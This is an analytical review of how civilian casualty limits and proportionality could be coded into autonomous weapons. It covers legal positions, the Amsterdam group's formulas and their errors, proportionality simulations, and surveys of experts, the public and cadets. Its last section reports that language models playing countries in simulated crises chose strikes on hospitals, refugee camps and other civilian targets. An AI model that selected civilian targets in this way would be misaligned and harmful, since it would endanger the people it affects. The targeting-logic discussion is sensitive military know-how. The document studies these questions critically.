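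The ICRC's position leaves little room for compromise on casualty limits for classes of target. Before activating a weapon, users must make sure that every strike it could make would be lawful throughout the area and period of its use, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, and to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Zając's limits for classes of target meet the condition on targets but not the one on places. His limits for named targets might escape the restriction, because the ICRC doesn't count a weapon as autonomous merely for locking on to a target that people have already picked.

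### Objections to putting a price on lives

Some critics reject pre-set casualty limits however often commanders revise them. Wagner (2021), in *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law*, argues that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar station at a particular moment would be worth. Zając agrees if "in advance" means before anyone knows which war or battle the station will be part of. If it means a few hours before the attack, he thinks the objection goes too far, because it would also rule out artillery shells and torpedoes, which take time to arrive. But those delays last from seconds to minutes, so the comparison supports limits that expire quickly and gives little support to limits that commanders revise every few days.

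Louise Doswald-Beck, an international lawyer, objected that one can't say a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając agrees if this means that nobody can arrive at an exact figure such as 241. But if it means that nobody can ever call one number clearly excessive and a lower one clearly acceptable, he replies that commanders and judges couldn't apply the rule at all. He expects reasonable people to agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one usually isn't.

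This reply justifies low casualty limits better than high ones. A weapon needs a single number, but the agreement Zając describes covers only the extremes. He mentions the philosopher Adil Haque's stricter ethical standard, under which soldiers should refrain from any attack that isn't clearly proportionate, and believes his own proposal would satisfy it. That seems right if commanders set the limit for a tank at one civilian, but it would be hard to defend if they set it at 20, the number Israeli officers could reportedly risk in a single strike in October 2023.

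Amoroso (2020), a professor of international law at the University of Cagliari, used the phrase "price tag" critically before Zając adopted it. He fears that setting acceptable harm in advance would reduce proportionality to arithmetic. A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) similarly describes proportionality as a matter of values and of interpreting the particular situation, not of numbers.

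Zając grants that this is right for major operations, which is why he wants a separate judgment for each named target. But he thinks decisions about single tanks and supply trucks are alike enough for a general rule, since an army makes tens of thousands of them in every war. He compares price tags to the formulas doctors use in emergency triage, or those health officials used to distribute COVID vaccines. Few people would have preferred each local doctor to decide vaccine priority by intuition.

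The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because a vaccine formula distributes a benefit among people who all stand to gain, while a casualty limit sets how many bystanders an army may kill for its own military gain, and those bystanders have no say. Zając's better argument is that soldiers already weigh civilian deaths against military gain, quickly and inconsistently, without telling anyone how many deaths they would accept. Other people can at least criticise a written limit.

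Winter emphasizes that benefit more strongly in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, arguing that policymakers, lawyers, ethicists and officers could set the values together before a war, away from the danger and confusion of battle. Governments could publish them as they publish rules of engagement, and even agree with one another to give civilian harm more weight.

Those setting a casualty limit for a class of target would first have to agree on what counts as the military advantage of destroying it. Winter points out that the advantage of destroying a tank could mean the friendly lives that tank would otherwise have taken, or what its destruction contributes to the success of a whole operation. Winter favours the broader reading, provided that planners count the harm just as broadly, including long-term damage to civilians' health. A government that counted only the advantage broadly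 could justify a much higher limit for the same tank.

### Whether a child should count for more

Amoroso also objected that a pre-set limit ignores differences among the civilians who may die. In his view, a child's life should weigh more than an adult's. Zając rejects this because he fears that once planners rank civilians, they are more likely to start treating some groups as acceptable targets than to take greater care over the rest.

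Provost and Wijenayake make the fullest case for the other side in *Collateral kids* (2024), arguing that when attackers know, or could reasonably find out, that children are among the likely victims, the law already requires them to give those deaths more weight. The proportionality rule doesn't mention children, and most experts conclude that all civilians count equally. But Provost and Wijenayake read the rule alongside the rest of the law, which gives children special protection in other respects. They add that lawyers already accept giving some objects more weight than others. The Yugoslavia tribunal, for instance, considered the symbolic value of the Old Bridge at Mostar when assessing proportionality.

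Provost and Wijenayake also draw on interviews about how armies behave. They spoke to ten current and former members of the militaries of five countries, including Israel and India, and found nobody indifferent to the presence of children. An Israeli military lawyer described a basic rule against killing children in targeted killings, though they note that Israel's assessments changed after October 2023. Ten interviews can't establish what armies in general do, and several other forces were reluctant to discuss the subject.

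They reject the charge that extra weight for children discriminates against adults, arguing that it takes no protection away from anyone and only increases the number of attacks that an army has to reconsider. With a casualty limit, whether this is true depends on how the weights are set. Suppose the limit is three, an adult counts as one and a child as two. A strike expected to kill two adults is still within the limit, while one expected to kill two children exceeds it. No adult is worse off. But planners could get the same ratio by counting a child as one and an adult as a half, and then a strike expected to kill six adults would be within the limit. Zając's fear is reasonable if planners can lower the weight of adults, or can raise the limit to offset the extra weight for children.

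Germany's guidelines for self-driving cars, which Winter describes, forbid manufacturers to weigh people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. The comparison gives Zając only limited support, because a car in an unavoidable crash will hit somebody, so sparing a child may mean killing an adult, whereas an army can usually call off the attack and spare both. Extra weight for children could still shift harm onto adults if the software used it to choose between two directions of attack.

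Provost and Wijenayake don't say how much more a child should count than an adult, but a weapon would need a figure. Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, complained of the same gap when he asked whether one dead child equals one dead adult or five.

The weapon would also have to recognise children, usually from their appearance alone. In February 2010, American drone analysts watching three pickup trucks in the Afghan province of Uruzgan reported one or two children, then changed the description to "adolescents". One analyst later took that word to mean ages 7 to 13, another 9 to 14. Helicopters attacked the trucks and killed between 16 and 23 people, and a military investigation concluded that everyone in the trucks was a civilian. If software mistook a child for an adult civilian, the child would still count as one civilian, as under Zając's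 equal weighting. The greater danger is that it would not count the child as a civilian. American forces have used the label "military-age male" without fixing an age for it, and in 2012 the Obama administration was reported to be counting all such males in a strike zone as combatants. Software that estimates age could leave a 14-year-old out of the civilian count even if it gave an eight-year-old extra protection.

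## A formula for proportionality from Amsterdam

A pre-set casualty limit stays the same until somebody revises it, even if the target has lost most of its value. In their 2022 paper *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers propose software that would keep recalculating both the expected harm and the military advantage as the situation changes. The paper turns the main rules on attacks into short formulas, which stay fixed while the software updates the numbers that go into them.

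The three researchers, based in Amsterdam and The Hague, designed this system only on paper. They call it deliberately optimistic because the software takes over every function of a commander, and they make no claims about whether engineers could build each part. They wanted to answer critics who think nobody can program rules like proportionality. An army could also use parts of the design separately. For example, a smart missile might run only the proportionality test.

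### From possible attacks to a decision

The software assesses "decisions", each a particular combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. If an air-defence vehicle stood beside a block of flats, for example, bombing the vehicle and hitting it with a small missile would be two different decisions.

The software first lists the available decisions. It then removes any aimed at people or objects that nobody may attack, such as civilians or soldiers who have surrendered. The 2022 paper called for this check but included no component for it. The group's more detailed *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023) added one. Without this filter, a civilian target could reach the scoring stage and pass if the military advantage was high enough. The group assumes that the filter works, and concedes that in practice it would need sophisticated recognition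 software.

Next, the software predicts the possible results of each remaining decision and how likely each result is. It scores every result for military advantage (MA) and incidental harm (IH). The MA score can combine narrower scores, such as those for ground gained and enemy activity disrupted.

A decision must then pass five tests:

| Test | What it requires | What people can adjust |
|---|---|---|
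| Treaties | The attack uses no prohibited weapon or method | The list of prohibitions |
| Goals | The attack reaches the commander's minimum on every score | The minimums |
| Choice of target | No other target offers a similar advantage for less harm | How close counts as similar |
| Minimising harm | No other decision has a lower ratio of harm to advantage | Nothing directly |
| Proportionality | The ratio of harm to advantage is no higher than *p* | The value of *p* |

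If several decisions pass, the software ranks them by military advantage. If none does, there is no attack.

The tests run again whenever new information arrives, up to what Kwik and colleagues call the execution moment, when somebody uses force that they can't undo. One of their examples is launching a weapon that nobody can recall, so the last test for such a weapon comes before launch. A drone that carries the software and can still turn away could keep testing until it strikes, but it can only account for changes that its sensors detect or that somebody reports to it.

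### What the coefficient decides

The 2022 test for proportionality is a single division. An attack is lawful if

IH / MA ≤ *p*

Here *p* is the proportionality coefficient. If harm is the number of expected civilian deaths and *p* is 0.5, each expected death requires at least two points of advantage.

For the air-defence vehicle, different values of *p* give these results:

| Situation | IH / MA | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1.2 | *p* = 2 |
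|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2/8 = 0.25 | Blocks | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| A: missiles spent | 2/2 = 1.0 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| B: families return | 12/8 = 1.5 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |

With *p* at 0.5, the weapon attacks at launch but would turn away after either change. With *p* at 2, it attacks in every case, even when it expects to kill 12 civilians. The facts are the same in every column, so the coefficient alone decides the outcome. (If the crew surrenders, the first filter removes any attack on them, and *p* is irrelevant.)

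Kwik and colleagues don't propose a value for *p* or say who would choose it. The effect of *p* also depends on the scale used to score advantage. If planners scored advantage out of 20 instead of 10, every score would double, and the same *p* would permit twice as many deaths. An officer could therefore loosen the rule by changing the scale, without changing *p*.

The law gives only a vague idea of how high *p* should be. *Disproportionate confusion about proportionality*, published by JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes American and Israeli defence cooperation, argues that harm slightly greater than the value of an attack isn't excessive, and that the word implies a much larger imbalance. On that reading, *p* would have to be well above 1 if a point of harm equals a point of advantage, but nobody has established what would make them equal.

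A commander can also tighten the system through the goals test. If the commander required an advantage of at least 5, the weapon would abandon the attack after Change A even with *p* at 2. A minimum score for civilian well-being would work like a casualty limit. If the commander set it at the equivalent of five deaths, it would stop the attack after Change B. These minimums make the system less dependent on one number, although a commander who wanted fewer restrictions could set them very low.

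### Choosing the least harmful attack

The formulas for choosing the least harmful attack look simpler than the proportionality test, but they contain more problems.

The 2022 formula for Article 57(3), on choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage, is:

If MA₁ ≈ MA₂ and IH₁ < IH₂, select target 1. Otherwise, select target 2.

The word "otherwise" covers too much. If target 1 has an advantage of 8 and target 2 has an advantage of 2, they aren't similar, so Article 57(3) doesn't apply. The formula still selects target 2, only because it is second on the list. The 2023 version avoids this but compares targets only when their advantages are exactly equal. It would not compare a target with an advantage of 8.0 whose destruction would kill ten civilians with a target with an advantage of 7.9 whose destruction would kill one.

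The test for minimising harm is to select the decision with the lowest IH / MA. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because a commander isn't legally expected to give up a large advantage for a small reduction in harm. But the deadlier attack can have the lower ratio. Suppose a large bomb would bring an advantage of 9 and kill three civilians, a ratio of 0.33, while a small missile would bring an advantage of 5 and kill two, a ratio of 0.4. Following the formula means choosing the bomb. A commander who needed only 5 points of advantage should choose the missile, since the duty is to reduce harm to civilians as far as feasible, not to get the most advantage per death.

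The order of the tests can also cause a problem. As written, the minimising test compares each decision with every other available decision, including those that fail the other tests. If a prohibited weapon had the lowest ratio, it would fail the treaty test, and every lawful weapon would fail the minimising test because its ratio was higher. The software would then find no permissible attack, which errs on the side of restraint. A programmer could correct this by running the minimising test last, only on decisions that had passed the other tests.

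### Uncertain outcomes

The software can't know beforehand what an attack will achieve or how many people it will kill. The group's answer in 2023 was to use expected values. For each decision, the software multiplies the score of every possible result by the probability of that result, and adds them up:

expected score = Σ (probability of the result × score of the result)

The calculation is the same for advantage and harm. It follows Gillard's view that an unlikely advantage should count for less, rather than van den Boogaard's proposal to treat the chance of success as a separate factor. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers returned to the subject in *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), which discusses how to combine the uncertainty of every attack with the scoring of its results.

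In Change A, using expected values can lead the weapon to attack a launcher that is probably empty. Suppose the weapon can't tell whether the vehicle has fired its missiles, and estimates a 60 percent chance that it has. The expected advantage is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. With two expected deaths, the ratio is 0.45, so the weapon attacks if *p* is 0.5. It would hold back only if the chance that the launcher was empty rose above two-thirds. A person with the same doubt might look again before killing two people, but the formula has no term for the value of waiting to find out more.

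The 2023 design can ignore rare disasters, because it counts only results with a "reasonable chance" of happening, which it defines with another threshold, *t*. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance that the strike will bring down the block of flats and kill 100 people, and otherwise it will kill two. If both results count, expected deaths are 0.97 × 2 + 0.03 × 100 = 4.94, and with an advantage of 8 the ratio is 0.62, so the attack fails. If *t* were set at 5 percent, the collapse would not be counted. Expected deaths would fall to 1.94 and the ratio to 0.24, and the attack would pass. The group suggests leaving out only extremely unlikely results, and only if the software is otherwise too slow. Even so, *t* can decide whether an attack goes ahead, and it receives far less attention than *p*.

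The group draws on Schmitt and Schauss's *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* for the legal side. Schmitt and Schauss reject the idea that one fixed level of certainty is always enough for an attack, and would judge an attack by what a reasonable attacker would do in the circumstances. A probability in a formula reflects the circumstances only if somebody estimated it well. Software given only what the general knew before the 2017 Mosul strike would probably have put the expected harm near zero.

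### An inequality that points the wrong way

The 2023 article also restated the proportionality test. Instead of harm, it scores the well-being of civilians (Civ), which is inversely proportional to harm, so a higher score means fewer casualties. The new test allows an attack if

ev_MA ≤ *p* × ev_Civ

where ev stands for expected value. The journal's web page and its PDF print the same inequality, so it isn't a conversion error. But it can't be right, because it makes an attack harder to justify as the military advantage rises.

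Some invented numbers show the effect. Let Civ be 10 divided by the number of expected deaths, and let *p* be 1 in the new test:

| Situation | MA | Expected deaths | Civ | 2022 rule, *p* = 0.5 | 2023 inequality, *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 8 | 2 | 5 | Allows (0.25) | Blocks (8 > 5) |
| A: missiles spent | 2 | 2 | 5 | Blocks (1.0) | Allows (2 < 5) |
| B: families return | 8 | 12 | 0.83 | Blocks (1.5) | Blocks (8 > 0.83) |

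Under the inequality as printed, the weapon would hold fire while the launcher was loaded and attack once it was empty. Changing *p* would not fix this. The danger to civilians is the same at launch as after Change A, so any *p* that allows an attack at launch also allows one after the change. An attack with no military advantage would always satisfy the inequality, and only the goals test could stop it.

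The mistake probably arose when the group replaced a score for harm with one for well-being. The new score falls as harm rises, so the equivalent of the 2022 rule is that the product MA × Civ must reach a minimum. With these numbers, a coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to a minimum of 20. The product is 40 at launch, 10 after Change A and about 7 after Change B, so the results again match those of the 2022 rule. The article's formula for minimising harm, printed directly below the faulty one, correctly uses this product.

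The article also gives the wrong equation numbers when it describes the software's components, which could mislead a programmer. Its reference for the proportionality test points to the rule on prohibited weapons.

These errors are in a theoretical article, and no known weapon uses the formula, but they show why somebody other than the author should check law that has been turned into code. Kwik and colleagues had written in 2022 that the tests would need formal and legal verification. Two simple checks, which lawyers can accept without agreeing on *p*, would have caught this mistake: if everything else stays the same, more military advantage should never turn a pass into a fail, and more harm should never turn a fail into a pass.

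The error is easy to find because the formula is explicit. If a neural network had been trained to make the whole judgment, the same mistake might have appeared only as strange behaviour in certain attacks. For a similar reason, Kwik and colleagues prefer explicit rules for the legal tests and would allow neural networks only to recognise objects, predict results and assign scores.

### Maathuis's simulations

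Clara Maathuis, a researcher at the Open University of the Netherlands, has built several other models of proportionality. *Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations*, written with Sabarathinam Chockalingam in 2023, uses networks of linked probabilities. One version classifies an attack as proportionate or disproportionate, and the other gives a degree of proportionality. Degrees suit a legal standard with a wide range of disputed cases. The models are meant to support human decision-makers, but an autonomous weapon would have to convert the degree into a yes-or-no decision.

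In *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025), Maathuis multiplies each possible harm and each military gain by its probability, as the Amsterdam group does, but then uses two thresholds. An attack is proportionate if the advantage is at least α times the harm, and disproportionate if the harm is more than β times the advantage. Maathuis gives no values for α and β, and with most pairs of values some attacks would be neither or both. If α is 1 and β is 2, an attack with an advantage of 8 is proportionate up to a harm of 8 and disproportionate above 16, so Change B, with a harm of 12, is neither.

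A gap like that could help in advising a commander, because it shows which attacks reasonable people may disagree about. For a weapon, someone would have to decide what it does when an attack falls inside the gap, and holding fire is the obvious choice.

Maathuis tested the model on 1,000 simulated attacks, and it classified 630 as proportionate and 370 as disproportionate. The split depends on which attacks were included in the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how many real attacks would be lawful.

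Maathuis's 2026 model, described in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation*, is more informative because it changes what counts as harm. It fills a 50-by-50 grid with imaginary attacks. Each attack has low, medium or high levels of injury, death and military advantage, and either damages civilian objects or doesn't. A table based on expert opinion lists a verdict for every combination. Maathuis ran the model once with physical harm only and once with psychological harm included. The treaty rule on proportionality mentions "injury to civilians" but doesn't specify whether that includes psychological injury.

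Counting psychological harm reduced the share of attacks judged proportionate at the start, although the attacks themselves were the same. The share fell from 49.0 to 46.5 percent according to the paper's text, or from 62.8 to 59.9 percent according to its table of results. The two sets can't both be right, but the drop is similar, at 2.5 percentage points in the text and 2.9 in the table.

In the second stage, each cell repeatedly adopts the verdict of most of its eight neighbours, which is meant to represent how nearby decisions influence one another. The text and the table contradict each other on the result. In the text, proportionate verdicts almost disappear, falling to 2.2 percent without psychological harm and 6.1 percent with it, while in the table they rise to 93.6 and 88.1 percent respectively.

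The table is more believable. According to the text, the disproportionate verdicts in the first run form 1,110 separate clusters, but a proportionate share of 2.2 percent is only 55 cells, far too few to keep that many clusters apart. The table lists eight clusters averaging 20.125 cells, or 161 cells, exactly the number left over after 93.6 percent of the cells. The table's figures for the second run don't match as well. If the table is right, counting psychological harm leaves fewer proportionate verdicts at the end as well as at the start. Maathuis's conclusion that counting this harm makes proportionate verdicts more resilient relies on the figures in the text.

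Whichever figures are correct, the second stage does not describe the law, because an attack doesn't become proportionate just because most of the attacks around it are. In the table's version, the share of attacks judged proportionate rises from 63 to 94 percent, though no attack has become less harmful. The simulation is more useful as a warning about officers, or networked weapons, that copy one another's judgments.

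### Where the scores come from

The Amsterdam formulas turn scores into verdicts, and the group describes two ways to produce those scores. An analyst could write a formula that calculates a score from the weapon, the number of soldiers and civilians, and the buildings nearby. Or people could score descriptions of many possible results, and a program could learn from these examples to score new results.

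The second method hides disagreement. Suppose half the people scoring a result rate its military advantage at 2 and the other half at 10. A typical program trained on their answers would learn a score of about 6. If three civilians are likely to die and the limit *p* is 0.5, the attack just passes, because the ratio of deaths to advantage is 0.5. With the lower score the ratio would be 1.5, three times the limit, so half the people whose judgment the software is supposed to represent would have blocked the attack. Experiments suggest that such disagreement is common even among experts.

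People would also assign the scores long before the attack. They could score "air-defence vehicle destroyed" highly without knowing that the enemy had run out of missiles, or that the offensive the vehicle threatened had been cancelled. The software can account for such facts only if they are in the description it receives. Any human judgment made in advance can go out of date, but here the judgment is spread over thousands of training examples and nobody can easily withdraw it.

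Kwik and colleagues accept that the scoring may be less transparent than the tests. They argue that the law sets no rigid standard for how commanders value advantage and harm, and that commanders couldn't explain in detail how they weighted each extra casualty. That is true, but a commander can answer questions about a particular attack. If an investigator asked why the software had allowed one, the log would show that 2 divided by 8 is less than 0.5, but not why the advantage was 8, which is what the investigator would want to know. By 2023 the group called the question of transparency controversial and asked for more legal, ethical and technical discussion.

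The group considers scoring the results, rather than balancing them, the central technical and moral challenge and the most controversial part of its proposal. It suggests that either a commander or the software could assign the scores. If the software did, people would still have some influence, because they wrote the scoring formula or labelled the examples. The group leaves open whether this influence amounts to human control.

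If a commander supplies the scores, the system is much less able to respond after launch, because someone must be available to lower the advantage score when the missiles are gone. If the software supplies them, it can respond to Change A by itself, but the value of a military gain is then set by a machine.

Taylor Woodcock worked with Zurek, van Engers and Magdalena Pacholska on an earlier weighting model. Their paper, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), already raised problems with explaining the model's results and with the standard of the "reasonable commander". According to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision-support systems on legal assessments in military* (2023), Woodcock has since concluded that decision-support systems currently cannot make the contextual and qualitative judgments that proportionality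 requires. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* warns that relying too much on computational models can displace human judgment of this kind and make harm to civilians seem normal.

### Whether lives and military advantage share a scale

A deeper objection is that no score could be correct, because human lives and military gains cannot be measured on a common scale. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes proportionality as a comparison of "elements of different nature". It adds, citing the ICRC's commentary, that the rule exists to make armed forces determine the limit in each situation. Armed forces that chose one coefficient for a whole campaign would not be doing so.

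But the law does require some kind of weighing. Gillard writes that an attacker must assign a value or weight to the expected harm and balance it against the value of the advantage. She also recommends that armed forces develop methods to help commanders assign those weights. People often compare unlike things, for instance when a government chooses between a hospital and a road.

But to divide deaths by advantage, a commander must know how much more one target matters than another, not just which matters more. Suppose planners rank a truck, a tank and an air-defence vehicle from least to most important, and score them 2, 4 and 8. Scores of 2, 5 and 6 would express the same ranking, and the planners' beliefs about the targets give them no reason to prefer either set. Yet if an attack on the air-defence vehicle would kill four civilians and *p* is 0.5, the attack passes with the first set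 (4/8 = 0.5) and fails with the second (4/6 = 0.67).

Harm is easier to measure, as long as it consists only of deaths. The group points out that every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. The group is less sure whether a health worker's death is worse than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. If the enemy's high command met in either building, reasonable commanders might disagree about attacking it. The formula still needs one number for all the harm. To produce it, programmers would also have to decide whether a child's death should count for more, as Provost and Wijenayake argue it should, and anyone who saw only the total couldn't tell what they had decided.

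The objection applies less to a choice between two weapons that would destroy the same vehicle equally well. The advantage is the same for both, so the software only has to predict which would kill fewer people, and it doesn't need *p* or a common scale. The group mentions that a commander could delegate only the minimising of harm to a drone and make every other judgment. The drone could then wait for a bus to pass or approach from the side away from the flats, while a person remained responsible for deciding whether the vehicle was worth attacking.

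## Experiments on how people and language models weigh civilian harm

The Amsterdam formula needs a value for *p*, the highest ratio of harm to advantage it allows, but its designers left it open. No treaty gives a number, but if people who know the law or the battlefield roughly agreed on how many civilian deaths a given target justifies, a programmer could use their answers. Researchers have asked academics, officers and the public this question. Others have studied which safeguards people would buy for a weapon, whether AI labels change a soldier's decision to shoot, and which targets language models choose in simulated wars.

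### How many deaths experts would accept

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues ran the most direct test, in *Unreliable Protection* (2020). They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Three of the five researchers, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, had already published detailed figures in a Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (2019).

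Each participant read about two attacks in a war between unnamed countries, one on the enemy's main headquarters and the other on a fairly small air base. Participants were told that no less deadly method would bring the same military gain, so that they would think only about proportionality. Those who accepted the target as legitimate then chose one of four answers. They could allow the attack only if no civilians would die, allow it for almost any number of civilian deaths, name the highest number of deaths they would accept, or say that they couldn't give a reasoned answer.

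Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, which suggests that they understood the rule. The public split fairly evenly between the extremes and a number. The people who gave a number disagreed widely:

| Group | Target | People giving a number | Median | Middle half of answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Headquarters | 66 | 125 | 50–500 | 2,027 |
| Academics | Air base | 69 | 50 | 15–100 | 527 |
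| Officers | Headquarters | 99 | 50 | 30–200 | 11,448 |
| Officers | Air base | 99 | 50 | 20–100 | 30,888 |
| Public | Headquarters | 196 | 47.5 | 10–100 | 53,393 |
| Public | Air base | 160 | 40 | 12–100 | 90,259 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would accept no more than 50 deaths, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. Zając's guess that reasonable answers could differ tenfold looks about right, though that range covers only the middle half of the academics' answers.

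Statman and colleagues proposed, as a rough test, that a group agrees if the middle half of its answers spans no more than the group's median. American academics, non-American academics, American officers and Israeli officers all failed this test for both targets. Non-American academics came closest, with a span 1.15 times their median for the headquarters. American officers did worst, at 5.43 times. Americans in both professions also tended to accept more deaths. The researchers think the wider spread and the higher numbers are connected, because people become less sensitive to differences between numbers as the numbers grow.

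Philosophers, lawyers and political scientists gave broadly similar ranges of answers, as did officers with and without combat experience, so choosing a different kind of expert wouldn't solve the problem. Nationality mattered more. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones. But they were surveyed years before the war in Gaza, and they were asked about much more valuable targets than the junior militants for each of whom the Israeli army reportedly accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths.

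The researchers also tested whether irrelevant details affected the answers. They asked some participants about an attack expected to kill 30 civilians before asking for a limit, and they varied the order of the two attacks. The mention of 30 deaths influenced the academics and the public, and the order influenced the academics, but the researchers detected neither effect among officers. This is mild evidence against Dorsey's fear that commanders will anchor on the first estimate they receive, though a questionnaire doesn't reproduce the pressure of approving a strike at night with many targets waiting.

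The study has other limits. Few academics gave a number, the officers came from only two countries, and the participants' answers had no real consequences. A commander would also know far more about a real headquarters than a short description can convey.

### Why the answers differ

Lawyers had expected disagreement. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) remarked that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably give different relative values to military advantage and civilian harm. It's tempting to assume that the commander would be the more permissive of the two. In the experiment, however, the academics' median for the headquarters was 125 deaths and the officers' was 50. (The academics included many philosophers, so this isn't a direct test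 of the remark.)

The committee also thought that people would disagree about what counts as a military target. In its report, on the ICTY website, it expected no dispute over simple cases, such as a munitions factory, which an army may attack, or an empty church, which it may not. Opinions may differ about communications networks, transport systems and petrochemical plants, which can serve both civilians and armies. Whether something counts as a military target may also depend on the aims of the war, which can change during the fighting.

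Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli law professor who replied to the experiment in the Hebrew report, attributes some of the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule and some to conflicting moral intuitions. He adds that participants may also have estimated the military advantage differently. Two officers who agree about the value of civilian lives will still give different limits if one imagines a headquarters that runs the whole war and the other imagines one with a backup nearby. Better information could reduce that part of the disagreement.

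Kremnitzer suggests expressing military advantage, where possible, as the number of lives an attack would save on both sides. This would give *p* a meaning, as the number of civilian deaths accepted for each life saved. Planners would still have to estimate the lives saved, which he concedes is difficult, and decide whether a soldier's life counts the same as a civilian's. He also proposes that officers imagine the enemy making an equivalent attack and ask themselves how many deaths among their own civilians they would consider justified.

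Political views probably affect these judgments too. In an earlier experiment, 331 lawyers and legal academics judged targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their answers responded to the relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences. People who agree on a number may also be counting deaths differently. The headquarters question asked for a single total, so participants who think, like Provost and Wijenayake, that a child's death should weigh more could not express that in their answers.

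### Which safeguards Australians would pay for

People who disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable might still agree on how to restrict a weapon. In a 2023 online experiment, 1,980 Australians designed an autonomous drone that can drop bombs and an autonomous submarine that clears mines. Each improvement cost money, and the budget covered at most about a quarter of the options.

The basic drone found and struck targets by itself, and participants learned that it had hit the intended target in 98 percent of cases. They could add features to the drone: human help with decisions, a restriction on where it operated, an emergency communication system, video recordings of its bombings, extra batteries, a swarm mode, or a clasp for spreading seeds. The submarine could detonate a mine once it had identified one with 99 percent certainty. Participants could give people a larger role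 in its decisions, add sonar sensors or batteries, or have more of it made in Australia and allied countries.

When asked directly, 54 percent supported autonomous systems that select and attack targets, and 33 percent did not. The opponents chose different combinations of features, and not all of them spent their budget on human control. Many participants cared at least as much about other things, such as reliability and whether someone could retrieve the system. For the submarine, the feature participants most often raised to a high level was the share of parts from Australia and its allies, closely followed by better sensors. A statistical analysis sorted participants into four groups by their submarine designs and three by their drone designs.

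The exercise was more realistic than asking people whether they value human control, since nearly everyone values it when it's free. People also had to choose between protections that work differently. A restriction on where the drone operates takes effect before launch and doesn't need a radio link, while an emergency communication system might let somebody intervene later. But the prices affected what people could buy, and no option stated how many civilian deaths it would prevent, so the results can't be used to set a casualty limit. They do suggest that the public would disagree about which safeguard a government should buy first.

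### Cadets who ignored the AI labels

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether people and software correct each other's mistakes, as a weapon's designers might hope. The 2024 experiment involved 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each acted as a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger appeared, and the gunner could shoot with a mouse click or hold fire. The orders were to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

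In one set of clips the stranger carried a rifle or a camera, and in the other a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels like those that Athena AI might produce, and some of the labels were wrong. Participants' rate of correct decisions showed no statistically significant difference between clips with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels.

The object in the stranger's hands mattered much more. The article gives no percentages for correct decisions. If its model is an ordinary logistic one, its estimates for the clearer footage imply that participants decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger held a camera. Participants were supposed to hold fire when they saw a camera, so they apparently shot most of the people carrying one. Correct labels did not noticeably help.

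Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on what they could see for themselves, partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. They acknowledge that AI might have more influence under other conditions. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a paper on the same project, notes that little evidence supports the common assumption that such labels improve ethical decisions.

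The results are evidence against relying on alerts alone instead of a veto like MinAI's. They are weaker evidence about proportionality, because the participants judged whether one person was a threat, not how much harm to bystanders a target justified. The participants could also see that person. An officer who receives a casualty estimate for a building hundreds of kilometres away has little else to go on, and may rely on the software much more.

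### Language models in simulated wars

Armed forces are also exploring language models as planning aids. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested Meta's LLaMA 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5. Each model ran 30 simulated crises, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In every crisis, six copies of the same model played different countries for 14 turns.

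On each turn, a country could take three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as power stations and ports, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty score based on the average number of civilian deaths in three real attacks. The scores ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, with a hospital at 210.

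| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average casualty score, turns 1–4 | Average casualty score, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

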